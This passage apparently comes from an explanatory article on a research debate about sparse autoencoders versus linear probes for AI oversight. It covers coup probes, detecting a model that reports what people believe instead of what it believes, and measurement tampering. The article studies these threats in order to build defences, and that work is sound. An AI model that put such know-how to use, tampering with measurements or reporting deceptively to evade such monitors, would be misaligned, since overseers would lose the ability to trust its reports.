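Simply deleting gendered words from the text also does well on this task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that the autoencoder method will work on harder ones. He still thinks almost no other technique could address the general problem. Another reader suggested that the method depends on training the autoencoder on text in which gender and profession don't always go together. Marks expects that the features would be about as easy to interpret if it were trained on the biased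 biographies alone.

#### Whether a linear probe counts as interpretability

The example also explains why Marks objected to the DeepMind team's conclusions from its experiments. He argued that restricting a probe to a few features tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts, and that even a perfect autoencoder might fail that test. He would consider it fairer to let people choose which features the probe may use based on their meaning, as he had done with the biographies.

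Marks also argued that a linear probe is not an interpretability method if researchers use it only as a classifier. On this view, the plain probe's success shows that interpretability as a whole was less necessary for the task, not just that autoencoders are a poor form of it. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it still counts against autoencoders if linear probes can do this and they cannot. The size of the gap was further evidence that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts.

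By this definition, a coup probe uses the model's internals without interpreting them, so it is the kind of baseline Shlegeris has in mind. The disagreement affects what researchers should try next. If autoencoders are the problem, a better way to find features might succeed, but if the task simply did not need interpretation, researchers should look for tasks that do.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He expects more from overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolate the part that matters, for example when no data distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what a person believes. One reader doubted that developers would often face this situation, since they could put the same effort into creating the missing data. That is a good objection for recognisable failures, where anyone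 can find the missing examples, such as biographies of women who are professors, but not for cases that people cannot label.

But Marks expects his own method to fail on the hardest version of this problem. Suppose one classifier tracks what is true and the other tracks what intelligent people think is true. The autoencoder might find a feature for each, but both would be active on the same texts, so people could not tell them apart by reading those texts. He hopes researchers could instead interpret a feature by its role in the model's computation. For example, another reader suggested that something is wrong if a feature for how clever the questioner is affects which answer the model gives, and not only how it phrases the answer.

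Marks sees measurement tampering as a more promising target. A classifier that predicts whether the camera will show a diamond has to use information about the cameras, which a classifier that tracks the diamond itself does not need. People may be able to recognise features about cameras even if they cannot follow the robber's plan. In 2024 he proposed that interpretability researchers try to beat the best results on the tampering datasets, and said he would worry about how useful their tools were elsewhere if they could not do this.
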